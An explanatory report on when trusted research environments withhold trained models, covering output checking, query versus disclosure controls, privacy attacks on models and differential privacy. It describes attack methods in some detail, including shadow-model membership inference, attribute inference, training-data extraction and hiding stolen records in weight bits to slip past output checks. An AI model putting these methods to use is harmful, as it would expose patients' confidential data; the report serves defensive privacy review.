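# Trained models that stay in a secure environment: when to withhold them and what to offer instead

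## What does it mean to release a model from a secure environment?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a program that detects breast tumours, a developer collects mammograms with known diagnoses. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program, called weights, until the program makes as few mistakes on those images as possible. The result is a trained model, which can also estimate the diagnosis for mammograms outside the collection.

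Releasing a model from a secure environment means letting a copy of it leave, which staff also call egress. A secure environment is a controlled computing system from which nobody may take anything without permission. Researchers train some models there because the examples are confidential, such as patient, tax or school records. But a model is mostly useful elsewhere, such as in a clinic or in another researcher's hands, so someone eventually asks to take it out. The operator then needs a test for deciding which models should leave, and something to offer instead when the answer is no.

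### Inside a trusted research environment

Most practical experience comes from trusted research environments (TREs), also called safe havens or secure data environments, where approved researchers analyse confidential data and staff check whatever leaves. The UK has around 100 TREs for health data, according to *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* (Jefferson and Smith, 2026).

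Researchers first submit an application describing the project and its public benefit, which the bodies responsible for the data and for research ethics must approve. They also take a training course and sign a declaration of their responsibilities. They then log in, often from their own laptops, to a remote desktop that holds only the records their question requires. The records are pseudonymised: names and other direct identifiers have been removed, but each row still describes one person. The desktop has no open internet connection, and researchers cannot copy and paste out of it. Within those limits, they can do more or less what they like with the data.

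Before any table or graph leaves a TRE, staff review it to prevent disclosure of personal data, a step known as output checking. At OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on health records, researchers first apply disclosure rules to their own results. They then request release of only the outputs the project needs, and two trained checkers review the request. Jefferson and Smith, citing a survey that was unpublished when they wrote, say that the vast majority of UK environments check outputs by hand.

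TREs usually arrange their rules under five headings, the Five Safes, which came out of the UK's Office for National Statistics. (Jefferson and Smith date the framework to 2003; UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework* puts it in the 2010s.)

- Safe people: only trained and authorised researchers get access.
- Safe projects: the data's owners approve each use as appropriate and in the public interest.
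- Safe data: researchers see de-identified records, and no more of them than they need.
- Safe settings: the work happens in a controlled system that prevents unauthorised use.
- Safe outputs: staff screen results and let out only those that disclose nothing about a person.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

A recent failure involving data, not models, shows what happens when the last of the five, the output check, is missing. From 2012, UK Biobank, a large British health study, let approved researchers download de-identified participant records if they agreed to delete them when the project ended. In mid-2024 it moved nearly all researchers onto a controlled platform, but the platform had no output check. In April 2026 UK Biobank learned that participant data was being offered on a Chinese online marketplace, and it found three listings. It believes that people using registered researchers'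 accounts had exported the records from the platform.

The marketplace took the listings down at once, and the oversight committee of UK Biobank (2026) believes that nobody bought anything. UK Biobank closed the platform until it could add an output check. For the older downloads, the committee could recommend only that UK Biobank remove them "as far as possible", by asking researchers to confirm deletion and auditing a selection of them. Recalling any file involves roughly these steps. A model file is no easier to recall than a table, and it is usually much smaller than the data behind it.

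*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the Swedish research institute RISE, explains that whoever holds a model's weights can run, copy and alter it unmonitored. If someone publishes a better method for extracting personal data from models a few years later, a provider who kept the model and only answered queries can tighten the rules, retrain the model or close the service, though it cannot take back the answers it has already given. A provider who gave out the weights can do none of this. A contract with a known recipient does not help much either. Brännvall and colleagues treat a model shared with a partner the same way as one on a public website, because every protection has to be in place before the file leaves.

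### What a checker can read

Training models inside TREs is becoming common. DARE UK is a programme that works on the country's infrastructure for sensitive research data. Its *Understanding the TRE landscape* reports from a 2025 survey that 70% of UK TREs now offer computing suited to AI, up from under half in 2023. Releasing the trained models is difficult because output checking was developed mainly for statistics.

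*Machine learning models in trusted research environments* (Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, 2023) explains why a table of regression coefficients is easy to check. Checkers divide results into safe and unsafe statistics. Frequency tables are unsafe because a cell may contain a single person whom a neighbour could recognise, so somebody has to look at each table. A regression coefficient summarises everyone in the data, and in practice nobody can work out an individual's record from it. Comparing two regressions that differ by one person does not expose that person either, because adding a record changes every coefficient. The exception is a regression on only one or two yes-or-no variables, whose coefficients are really group averages, but a checker can easily spot this kind of regression.

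Ritchie and colleagues think a machine learning model differs in several ways from a statistical model with more coefficients. A very large statistical model might have a hundred or so coefficients, whereas a machine learning model may have millions, normally in a binary file that a person cannot read. With so many coefficients, some are more likely to fit one unusual individual closely. Some models also contain actual training records. A support vector machine, a common type of classifier, needs some of its original training examples to make predictions, so releasing the model also releases those examples.

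Software can have the same effect by accident. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), from GRAIMATTER, a UK project on how TREs should check models, warns that a standard regression function in the statistical language R saves the training data inside the model file by default. Comparing the file's size with the data's catches this particular mistake.

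Even with better tools for opening the file, a checker could miss a disclosure. DARE UK gives the example of a decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of questions. With patience, a checker can go through one tree and confirm that no end point describes just one person. But many models combine many trees, each built on part of the data. The disclosure may then lie in the overlap between end points of different trees, so checking each tree separately would not find it. Reel, Cole and Jefferson, three members of the project, report that its experiments confirmed that a person cannot tell by looking whether a model discloses anything. TRE staff therefore have to test how the model behaves, for instance by trying the attacks an outsider might use.

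Ritchie and colleagues add that the profession never defined disclosure very exactly. Checkers relied on recognising it when they saw it. With a model, they have to interpret a set of risk measures instead, and nobody has agreed what level is acceptable. However, a TRE can spend far longer checking a model than a regression, because a machine learning project tends to end in one definitive model, while a statistician may produce a great many regressions in a project.

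### Two kinds of access and two kinds of control

What an outsider can learn also depends on how much of the model they can reach. White-box access lets them see the weights and structure, while black-box access only lets them submit an input, such as an X-ray, and receive the model's answer, such as the probability that the X-ray shows a tumour. Anyone with a copy in an ordinary open format has white-box access, and can also query the model as often as their computer allows.

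That second freedom, to query the model without limit, matters on its own. As DARE UK explains, a model is a function from inputs to outputs, and anyone who can run it on any inputs, as often as they like, can map the function without seeing the weights. Hiding the weights therefore protects less than it seems to unless somebody also limits the queries.

GRAIMATTER's main distinction is between model disclosure controls and model query controls. Model disclosure controls make the model itself safe to hand over, assuming its holder can query it without limit. They include training methods that obscure each person's contribution, restrictions on risky settings, and tests of the model against attacks before release. Model query controls restrict who may use a model and how, but the model may still contain personal data. For example, a web service might admit only registered users, cap the number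 of queries, or accept only inputs that belong to real patients.

DARE UK argues that disclosure controls and query controls, properly applied, both leave the end user with only anonymous information. Disclosure controls make the model itself anonymous, while query controls do this only for its answers. The project declined to recommend one over the other. Disclosure controls let anyone use and examine the model, which helps peer review, but they can make its predictions worse. Query controls permit a more accurate model, but somebody has to run and pay for the service that provides it, and other researchers find the model harder to work with. Some projects will need both, such as when a model is built into hospital software, which can limit queries but is fairly easy to hack compared with a secure web service.

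If the TRE runs the service, no copy of the model leaves the environment. If the research group or a third party runs it, a copy has left, and the data's owner may need a legal agreement with the new host.

### From open release to complete withholding

Several arrangements fall between handing out copies of a model and refusing all access. They differ mainly in what the operator can still do once someone has started using the model.

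| Arrangement | What the user gets | Access | What the operator can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | A copy, available to anyone | White-box | Nothing that affects existing copies |
| Licensed copy | A copy, on contractual terms | Usually white-box | Enforce the contract |
| Remote execution | Permitted results of code that runs where the model is | As the operator allows | Refuse results or end access |
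| Query-only access | Answers through a fixed interface | Black-box | Limit, change or close the service |
| Complete withholding | No use of the model outside | None | Reconsider |

A licence can forbid attempts to extract personal data, confine the model to a stated purpose, and let the operator sue a licensee who breaks the terms, but it cannot bring back a file that has been released. Remote execution is already familiar for data. Ritchie and colleagues describe remote job servers, to which users send code and from which they receive results without seeing the records. An operator could treat a model in the same way, letting outside researchers run their own tests on it, perhaps even on its weights, while the file stays in the secure environment.

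Policies on releasing trained models vary widely. UK Biobank's undated guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, lets researchers pass a trained model to third parties unless it could retrieve participant-level data or generate an equivalent, and researchers must decide for themselves whether it could. At the University of Dundee's TRE, staff, not researchers, assess the risk by attacking the model with testing tools, and HIC Services' *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* warns applicants that release cannot always be guaranteed. UK LLC, a TRE for long-running population studies and linked records, does not release AI models "under any circumstances", according to its May 2026 policy. It calls this position cautious and keeps it under review.

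UK LLC's rule spares its staff a judgement that the field cannot yet make reliably, which is a good reason for the rule. But the rule also limits the research. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025), a study of how to screen models for release, points out that when researchers cannot export their models, nobody else can reproduce their results. Clinics also cannot use a model that stays inside the TRE unless the TRE is willing to host it as a service.

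### Two reasons for keeping a model in

All three policies depend on what a model might reveal about the people in its training data. The other reason for withholding a model is what it would enable its users to do. The TRE literature mostly doesn't cover this. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge risks from a model's intended use but put them outside their paper's scope, and DARE UK leaves them to the ethics review that every TRE project already goes through.

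An AI company's main reason for withholding a model can be the harm people could do with it. The internal systems where the company trains and runs unreleased models are also secure environments, if neither outsiders nor staff can take anything out without permission. A company might train a model without any confidential records and still keep it on its own servers because, for example, anyone with the weights could use it to break into computer networks.

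Training methods that hide each patient's contribution protect privacy but do little about harmful abilities, which do not depend on any one person's record. Query controls can address both risks, because a host that sees each request can refuse those that might expose patient data or help someone do harm. A model may also pose only one of these risks. One that predicts hospital waiting times is unlikely to help anybody do harm, but its file may still contain the patient records it was trained on.

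## What can a trained model reveal about the people in its data?

An attacker can use a trained model to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or to fill in details about someone they already know was there. Some models also reproduce parts of the records, and a few store whole records in the model file. How much a model reveals depends on its type, the amount of training data and what the attacker already knows.

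### Models that store their training records

Most models need only their weights after training, but an instance-based model keeps some or all of its training records because it makes each prediction by comparing the new case with old ones. The simplest kind is k-nearest neighbours, whose file is essentially a copy of the dataset. To predict whether a patient will survive a hospital stay, the model finds the few stored patients who most resemble the new one and checks how many of them survived.

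A support vector machine usually keeps fewer records. It draws a boundary between two groups, such as patients who survived and patients who died, and only the records near the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect its position. If the boundary is straight, software can reduce it to one weight per variable and drop the records. A kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two records are, lets the boundary curve, but the model then has to compare every new patient with the stored records. *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021) classes both types as instance-based.

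DARE UK illustrates the problem with an invented story about a support vector machine that was trained on a real, public, anonymised dataset. The model predicts whether patients will survive a hospital admission. It is very accurate, and its developers ask to export it to hospitals. TRE staff open the file and find exact copies of 441 of the 798 patient records, which can't be removed because the model would not work without them. The researchers can either train a different type of model (or a version with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on each person's influence) or keep the file behind a service that limits queries.

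This leak is fairly easy to catch, because a checker who knows the type of model knows what its file must contain. The researchers and the TRE could also have resolved the issue before training began.

### Membership inference

A model can reveal information about the people in its training data even if it doesn't store their records. Models often make more confident predictions on records they were trained on than on new ones. Membership inference uses that difference to work out whether a known person's record was in the data.

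Just knowing that someone's record was in the training data can reveal sensitive information about them. In another of DARE UK's cases, a model predicts how well cancer patients will respond to a drug, and everyone in its training data had cancer. An attacker knows from public sources that a local member of parliament (MP) is an overweight 62-year-old smoker with diabetes, asthma and slightly high blood pressure. If the attacker can show that the MP's record was in the training data, they have also shown that he had cancer.

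The attacker invents patients and trains an imitation of the real model, called a shadow model, on some of them. The attacker knows which patients the shadow model was trained on, so they can compare its confidence for those patients and the others, and train a second model to tell the two groups apart. They then enter the MP's details into the real model and pass its confidence to the second model, which estimates whether he was in the real model's training data. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) credits Shokri and colleagues (2017) with the method.

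Sometimes an attacker can see the pattern without a second model. DARE UK imagines a model that charities use to predict which drug users will become insolvent. It gives probabilities near 75% or 25% for people in the training data, and about 50% for everyone else. A recruitment agency obtains a copy and notices the pattern by entering the details of people who have publicly said they took part in the study. It then rejects any applicant who scores near 75% or 25%, assuming they are probably a drug user. DARE UK made up small datasets for this story and the MP's, so the stories show how the attacks work but not how often they would succeed.

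The basic shadow-model attack has a weakness, which is that it applies one rule to everybody. A model may be very confident about a typical patient whether or not that patient was in its data. The likelihood-ratio attack corrects for this by asking how the model would treat this particular person in either case:

1. The attacker trains many reference models on similar data, some with the person's record and some without it.
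2. Each reference model gives a confidence for the record, which produces one spread of values for "in the data" and another for "not in the data".
3. The attacker enters the record into the real model and notes its confidence.
4. They divide the probability of that confidence under the first spread by its probability under the second.

Suppose the reference models are about 97% confident about a typical patient when the record was in their training data and 96% when it was not. A confidence of 97% from the real model is then almost no evidence of whether it was trained on that patient's record. For a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses, the figures might be 90% and 40%, and a confidence of 88% would be strong evidence of membership. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (Nemecek, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the likelihood-ratio attack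 finds about ten times as many members as earlier methods when the attacker can tolerate few false alarms.

### Why average accuracy misleads

The tolerance for false alarms matters because most people an attacker might ask about are not in the training data. Suppose 10,000 people live near a hospital and 100 of them are in the data. Without using the model, an attacker who guesses that a particular resident is in the data has a 1% chance of being right. Two attacks on the model might perform as follows.

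| | Indiscriminate attack | Selective attack |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged (true positives) | 55 of 100 (55%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Non-members flagged (false positives) | 4,455 of 9,900 (45%) | About 10 of 9,900 (0.1%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 55% | About 55% |
| Chance that a flagged person is a member | About 1.2% | About 50% |

The indiscriminate attack barely improves on the attacker's starting guess, while the selective attack produces a list of about 20 people, half of whom are in the data. Yet the two attacks have equally low balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of members and the share of non-members that an attack classifies correctly.

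The last row comes from a formula that DARE UK gives for the probability P that a flagged person is a member:

P = (A × TPR) / (A × TPR + (1 − A) × FPR)

Here A is the proportion of members among the people the attacker tests, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. For the selective attack, the formula gives (0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 0.50. The result depends heavily on A. If the attacker had good reason to think that half the people on a list were members, the indiscriminate attack would raise the chance that a flagged person is a member from 50% to 55%, and the selective attack would raise it to 99%.

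Another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), has the same fault. It is the chance that an attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 means guesswork and 1 means perfect separation. DARE UK imagines an attack on 100 members and 100 non-members that scores ten of the members at exactly 1, ten of the non-members at exactly 0 and everyone else at random. The attacker can be certain about ten members, yet the AUC is only about 0.595, within the range of 0.38 to 0.62 that DARE UK would expect from chance.

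Researchers have therefore moved towards reporting how many members an attack finds at a very low false positive rate, as *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) describes. This measure is still an average over people. According to *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), Knolle and colleagues found that membership inference against medical models was nearly perfect for some patients. A TRE that checks only the overall score could release a model that lets an attacker infer, with almost no error, that those patients were in the training data.

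### A million simulated attacks

GRAIMATTER tested how widespread the problem is among the kinds of model TRE researchers commonly build. DARE UK reports that the project ran 1,066,950 experiments on tabular public health datasets. It split each dataset into three equal parts, and repeated the split five times: one part to train the model under attack, one for the attacker's shadow model and one for testing. The models were of seven types, including decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees) and support vector machines, with 12 to 3,840 combinations of settings for each type. The results cover only models that performed their intended task reasonably well, because researchers would not ask to release the others.

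The project varied what the attacker had. In three scenarios, the attacker trained a shadow model on records from the same source, synthetic imitations of them, or an unrelated breast cancer dataset. In a fourth, the "worst case", the attacker used no shadow model and learned directly from the real model's confidence on its own training and test records. DARE UK concedes that anybody with those records would have no need to attack, but the worst case is meant to estimate the most that any attacker could achieve.

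The worst-case test gave the highest risk estimates on average. It often flagged models that the shadow-model attack had passed, and the reverse almost never happened. DARE UK argues that a model which fails only the worst-case test is still dangerous to release, because it has a weakness that a better attack might exploit later. Even fairly simple models can leak. In the experiments, decision trees, random forests and support vector machines were all vulnerable with some settings.

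Settings that were safe on one dataset were not always safe on another. With some combinations of settings for a random forest, the attack's AUC was 0.5 on one dataset, which is no better than guessing, and 1.0 on another. TRE staff therefore cannot approve a model just because the same settings were safe last time. The project also trained a model on its results from one hospital dataset to predict which settings would be vulnerable on another, with a weighted accuracy of 88%. This could help researchers avoid vulnerable settings early on, although DARE UK still recommends attacking each finished model.

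### Attribute inference and model inversion

In attribute inference, the attacker uses partial knowledge of someone in the data to work out the rest. DARE UK's MP appears again in this example, this time in the training data of a model that predicts the risk of cancer from 200 patients' records. The attacker knows that he is 62, smokes, and has diabetes and asthma, but not his weight or blood pressure. The hospital recorded four categories of weight and five of blood pressure, which makes 20 possible combinations, so the attacker simply tries them all. One combination, overweight with slightly high blood pressure, gets a confidence of 93.8%. The next best gets 57.7%. The attacker concludes, correctly, that the first is the MP's real record. (DARE UK's table of responses gives the blood pressure as "high", but its text and the MP's training record both have "slightly high".)

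The attacker can do this with twenty queries, without seeing the weights. DARE UK suggests that different settings and a much larger dataset, with many patients who share the MP's characteristics, would have prevented the attack.

An attacker can also guess correctly because the model has learned a general pattern. If a model has learned that heavy smokers tend to have high blood pressure, it improves guesses about every heavy smoker, including those outside its training data. GRAIMATTER separated this effect from leakage of the training data by dividing how often an attacker could correctly fill in an attribute for people in the training data by how often the attacker could do so for people outside it. A ratio above 1 means that the model has kept something specific about its training patients. For a random forest that predicted deaths in hospital, the ratio was above 1 for some attributes,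 including whether a patient had hypertension, and below 1 for others.

Model inversion works backwards from a model's answer to an input that would produce it. An attacker might start with a blank image and repeatedly adjust it to raise the model's confidence in a chosen answer. If that answer stands for one person, as in a face-recognition model, the resulting image may resemble that person. In a model that sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour", each answer may cover thousands of patients, and the image would then look more like a blurred average of them. Inversion is therefore mainly a worry when an answer covers one person or a handful.

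### Models that repeat what they learned

Generative models produce text, images or records, and sometimes reproduce pieces of their training data. Researchers first demonstrated this on a large scale with language models. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* describes the method, in which an attacker generates a great deal of text and picks out the passages to which the model assigns a much higher probability than another model does. Researchers recovered hundreds of training passages word for word from GPT-2, an early language model (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*). Rare passages leaked at much higher rates than common ones, which is a concern for medical records, where the rarest cases are often the easiest to recognise.

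#### Health records

It is hard to tell memorisation from medical knowledge in a model trained on health records. If a model continues a history of insulin prescriptions with a diagnosis of diabetes, it may have learned only that insulin is used to treat diabetes. Researchers therefore compare the model's predictions for patients in the training data with its predictions for held-out patients, whose records were not used in training. They also add canaries to the training data, which are random sequences that a model can reproduce only by memorising them.

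In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the records of 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public research dataset of de-identified hospital records. The model takes a patient's history as a series of codes for diagnoses, drugs, test results and other events, and predicts what comes next. Given 320 to 400 codes from a history, it predicted the next 100 only slightly better, by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, for patients in the training data than for patients held out of it.

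They next tried to extract diagnoses of depression. For each of 300 training patients with depression, they entered the shortest opening that matched nobody else in the data and generated 20 continuations. Depression appeared in 16.4% of them. For held-out patients with depression the figure was 16.8%, so having a patient's record in the training data gave the attacker no advantage. (The prompts were short, and depression often appears late in a record, so the test could have missed some memorisation.)

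In the canary test, the researchers retrained the model with a random label, A or B, at the end of every patient's record. The AUC for recovering the right label was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for held-out ones. When they deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients, the AUC for training patients was 1.000. So the test can detect strong memorisation, and the large model showed little. But a TRE project on a rare disease may have closer to 1,000 patients than to the large model's 228,508.

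#### Clinical notes

Free text seems to be much riskier. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) took two ready-made language models, each with eight billion weights, and fine-tuned (further trained) them to diagnose patients from hospital notes. They used 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System and deliberately left in names and other identifiers to see how many the models would reproduce.

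In 10,000 responses, one of the models reproduced 3,192 identifiers that the researchers could match to the original notes: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers also read 200 responses that overlapped noticeably with the notes, and found another 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed and 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of drug or alcohol use. A TRE would normally remove direct identifiers before training, but software that misses identifiers in a model's responses may also miss them in the notes, and removing names leaves the other sensitive details in place.

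Longer prompts drew out more text. With 50-token prompts (a token is a word or part of a word), 2.3% of the same model's responses matched the training notes for at least 30 tokens in a row. With 500-token prompts, 28.2% did. The model matched the notes in 7.2% of responses even before it was fine-tuned on them, so some of the matching text is standard hospital phrasing and the rest is due to the fine-tuning.

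In the other model, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. A developer who stopped training early, when accuracy peaked, would therefore still have released a model that had memorised patients' notes.

#### Medical images

*Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis* (Dar, Ghanaat and colleagues, 2023) found that image generators trained on heart and knee scans memorised some of them. Researchers had hoped to share the output of such models freely in place of real scans. A larger study, *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025), found that diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, memorise more of their training data than two older types of generator do, but also make better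 images. Training for too long increased memorisation. Using smaller models, using larger datasets and adding slightly altered copies of the training images each reduced it.

According to the study's 2024 preprint, adding training images made each generated image less likely to copy a patient's scan, but slightly increased the total number of scans the model memorised. The lower rate helps protect patients when a recipient sees only a few generated images, but it helps less when someone has a copy of the model and can keep generating more.

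#### Genomes

A leaked genome would be especially serious, because people can't change their DNA and it also reveals information about their relatives. Nemecek and colleagues planted 100 random DNA sequences in small training sets of 1,000 sequences, some once and others up to 20 times. They then fine-tuned four models and tried to recover each planted sequence from its opening. With the largest model, Evo, which has seven billion weights, they recovered every planted sequence in all three datasets of real DNA, including those planted only once. With a small model, they recovered 8 to 12% of the sequences planted once and 88 to 100% of those planted 20 times.

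Extraction recovered only about 12 to 15% from a third model, DNABERT-2, no matter how often a sequence appeared. A checker who ran only that test could easily have passed the model. But it also predicted the planted sequences much better than new DNA, and membership inference worked about as well on it as on the others, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.79 across all the models and datasets.

These were planted sequences in very small datasets. Mao and colleagues attacked Evo 2, a publicly available model, without altering it. They entered short stretches of DNA from viruses that infect bacteria and from plasmids (small loops of DNA, found mostly in bacteria), and generated up to 30 continuations of each. They reasoned that if many continuations agree, the model is probably reproducing training data. Of 888 groups of similar continuations, 85 (just under 10%) matched at least 500 letters of training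 data.

However, related organisms share a lot of DNA, so a match can come from a relative of the training sequence. After removing repeated matches and repetitive DNA, the researchers had 22 clear cases, and only four survived their strictest check for close relatives. The attack recovered real training data, but rarely. None of the DNA in that test came from people, and neither study tried to extract a patient's genome.

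### Data hidden on purpose

The leaks so far have been accidents of training, but a dishonest researcher could also use a model to smuggle records past the output check. Stibbe and colleagues' model has 49.5 million weights. If the file stores each weight as 32 binary digits, somebody could replace the last digit of every weight with a digit of stolen data, and the predictions would hardly change. This would hide about 6 megabytes, or about 27 characters for each of the 228,508 patients, enough for a date of birth, a postcode and a few diagnosis codes. Simulated attacks would probably miss this, because they test a model's behaviour, which would be almost the same.

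GRAIMATTER's software offers some protection. According to DARE UK, it saves a snapshot of a model as soon as training ends and compares the snapshot with the version the researcher later submits for release. In one test, someone trained a random forest with unsafe settings and then edited the settings to make them appear to follow the TRE's rules. The software detected the change and recommended against release. The same comparison should reveal weights altered after training, provided the researcher cannot tamper with the snapshot.

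A researcher could deliberately hide data in a model during training. They could add made-up inputs whose "correct" answers contain patients' details, then enter those inputs again once the model was outside to retrieve the details. To catch this, staff would have to read the training code or rerun it themselves. The risk is probably small, since trusted research environments (TREs) vet their researchers and a dishonest one could already copy records from the screen, but a model file could hold far more than anyone could write down.

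### How realistic are the attacks?

A common objection is that these attacks assume an attacker who already knows nearly everything. The attacker needed the MP's age, habits and several of his diagnoses to test whether he was in the cancer data. The likelihood-ratio attack also needs data similar to the real training data and enough computing power to train many models.

The best evidence for the objection comes from health-record models. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker would have to know to extract sensitive diagnoses from another model trained on MIMIC-IV. They counted a diagnosis as revealed if it appeared in more than 30% of the histories the model generated from a prompt. No diagnosis was revealed when the prompt contained only basic facts, such as the patient's age. When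 it contained the first 50 codes of the patient's record, excluding any that directly concerned the condition, the model predicted a mental health condition for 202 prompts and was right about 72% of the time.

Even those successes are not all leaks. In one case, the model predicted HIV from a very low count of a certain immune cell, as a doctor might. In a more suspicious case, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose prompt contained little besides a history of falls and a short emergency visit. But an attacker who has the first 50 codes of someone's hospital record has already seriously breached their privacy.

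The amount of training data matters too. Nemecek and colleagues cite work by Duan and colleagues, who found that membership inference does barely better than guessing against language models trained on very large collections of text. Models fine-tuned on small, specialised datasets remained vulnerable to it.

There are good replies to the objection, though. Some people, such as a former spouse, an employer or a journalist who has been following an MP, do know a lot about a patient and may lack only the single fact that the model reveals. The attacker's own data also need not closely resemble the original data. In GRAIMATTER's experiments, shadow models trained on the unrelated breast cancer data in some cases did only slightly worse than those trained on records from the same source. An attacker may not even need the record that the model was trained on. *Memorisation bias in medical AI*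 found that training on a patient's old records also shifts a model's predictions for that patient's later ones, even when their health has changed. This suggests that a recent scan or blood test might be enough to show that somebody's earlier records were in the data.

Real breaches are harder to assess. Researchers ran all the experiments above on models that they had trained themselves or that were already public. The closest to a real breach was the extraction from GPT-2, which recovered real training text from a publicly released model, but that text came from the public web. A TRE also cannot conclude much from never having heard of an attack on one of its models, because anyone who holds a copy can query it in private. The TRE would probably find out only if the attacker published or used what they found.

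The objection is therefore fairly strong for a model trained on the coded records of hundreds of thousands of varied patients, because an attacker needs to know a lot already to learn very little more. It is much weaker for a model trained on a small group who share a stigmatised condition, because establishing that someone was in the group is enough to reveal the condition. It is weakest for a language model trained on clinical notes, which may repeat a patient's details to someone who was not looking for that patient.

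## Can private training or synthetic data make a release safe?

Most of the attacks described so far work because a model behaves differently when a particular person's record was in its training data. Differential privacy limits that difference with a mathematical guarantee, which also covers attacks not yet invented. A strong enough guarantee can make a model safe to release, but it often makes a medical model noticeably worse. Synthetic data, meaning artificial records generated to resemble the statistical pattern of real ones, has no guarantee of its own, so its safety depends on the procedure that produced it.

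### The definition of differential privacy

Imagine two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, a review of 74 studies, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M, such as training a model, satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every set of possible results O:

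Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

This means that one person's record cannot make any result much more likely than it would have been without it. The probability can change by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 when epsilon is 0.1, 2.7 when it is 1 and nearly 3,000 when it is 8. Delta is a small allowance for exceptions to this limit, and when it is zero the privacy is called "pure". The review recommends a delta no larger than one divided by the number of records. Even that is permissive, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen patient's full record would meet it.

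DARE UK explains differential privacy through an attacker who knows everything in the TRE except whether the training data included person A or person B. If the procedure always gave the same result from the same data, the attacker could run it once with A and once with B and see which result matched the release. A differentially private procedure must therefore involve randomness. An exact average is not differentially private, even over a million people, and meeting the common TRE rule against publishing figures on fewer than five people does not make a statistic differentially private either.

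The simplest private procedure is a noisy count. Suppose a TRE wants to publish the number of its patients who have HIV. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the TRE can add random noise from a Laplace distribution, with a typical size of 1/ε. With an ε of 1, the published figure is usually off by a patient or two. With an ε of 0.1, it is usually off by about ten, which is a negligible error in a count of 5,000 but too large for a count of 12 to be useful.

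### How noisy gradient training works

A model has no such obvious limit on one person's influence, so the training procedure has to impose one. The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how to adjust the model to reduce its error on a record. DP-SGD works as follows:

1. The software picks a random batch of training records.
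2. It computes a separate gradient g for each record in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C, by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. Gradients already shorter than C stay as they are.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the batch size.
5. It adjusts the weights slightly, using this noisy average.
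6. It repeats these steps many times, while a program called a privacy accountant tracks the total epsilon for a chosen delta.

Clipping limits how far any one record can move the weights in one step, and the noise is large enough to hide a movement of that size. The developer has to choose the clipping threshold C carefully, because a low value discards much of what the model could learn from the records and a high value requires more noise.

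DP-SGD is also slower than ordinary training because it computes a gradient for each example instead of only one average gradient per batch. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025), adding DP-SGD raised the training time from 486 to 2,012 seconds.

Another method, private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE), splits the records among many "teacher" models. The teachers vote on how to label some public, unlabelled data, and the developer adds noise to the vote counts. A "student" model then learns from the public data and the winning labels, and only the student leaves the TRE. Mohammadi and colleagues say that PATE generally does well when suitable public data exists. A TRE project on a rare disease may lack such data, or may have too few patients to divide among the teachers.

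### What can break the guarantee

Once DP-SGD has finished, its privacy guarantee covers any later use of the weights, including unlimited queries to the model, as long as nobody goes back to the training records. This makes private training a model disclosure control. Repeated queries gradually use up the protection of a system that consults the records for each answer, but not that of a finished model, because DP-SGD adds its noise during training. The published version of the review, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, incorrectly warns that repeated queries also use up the protection of a privately trained model.

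However, the guarantee depends on how the researchers trained and chose the model. DARE UK imagines researchers who train a model without privacy protection, then train fifty private ones and release whichever most resembles the original. This procedure is not private, even though each of the fifty models was, because the researchers used the records again to make their choice. DARE UK recommends that TRE staff choose the random seed for the final version without knowing how well the resulting model performs.

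Staff also cannot confirm the guarantee by inspecting a finished file, because it depends on how the model was trained. According to Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, SACRO-ML, a software package that grew partly out of GRAIMATTER, helps by automatically running the private version of a training algorithm where one exists. The TRE sets limits on epsilon in a file that researchers cannot edit.

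### What epsilon buys

With pure differential privacy, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that someone was in the data by at most e^ε. If the attacker starts with a belief of A, the most it can rise to is:

P = (A × e^ε) / (A × e^ε + 1 − A)

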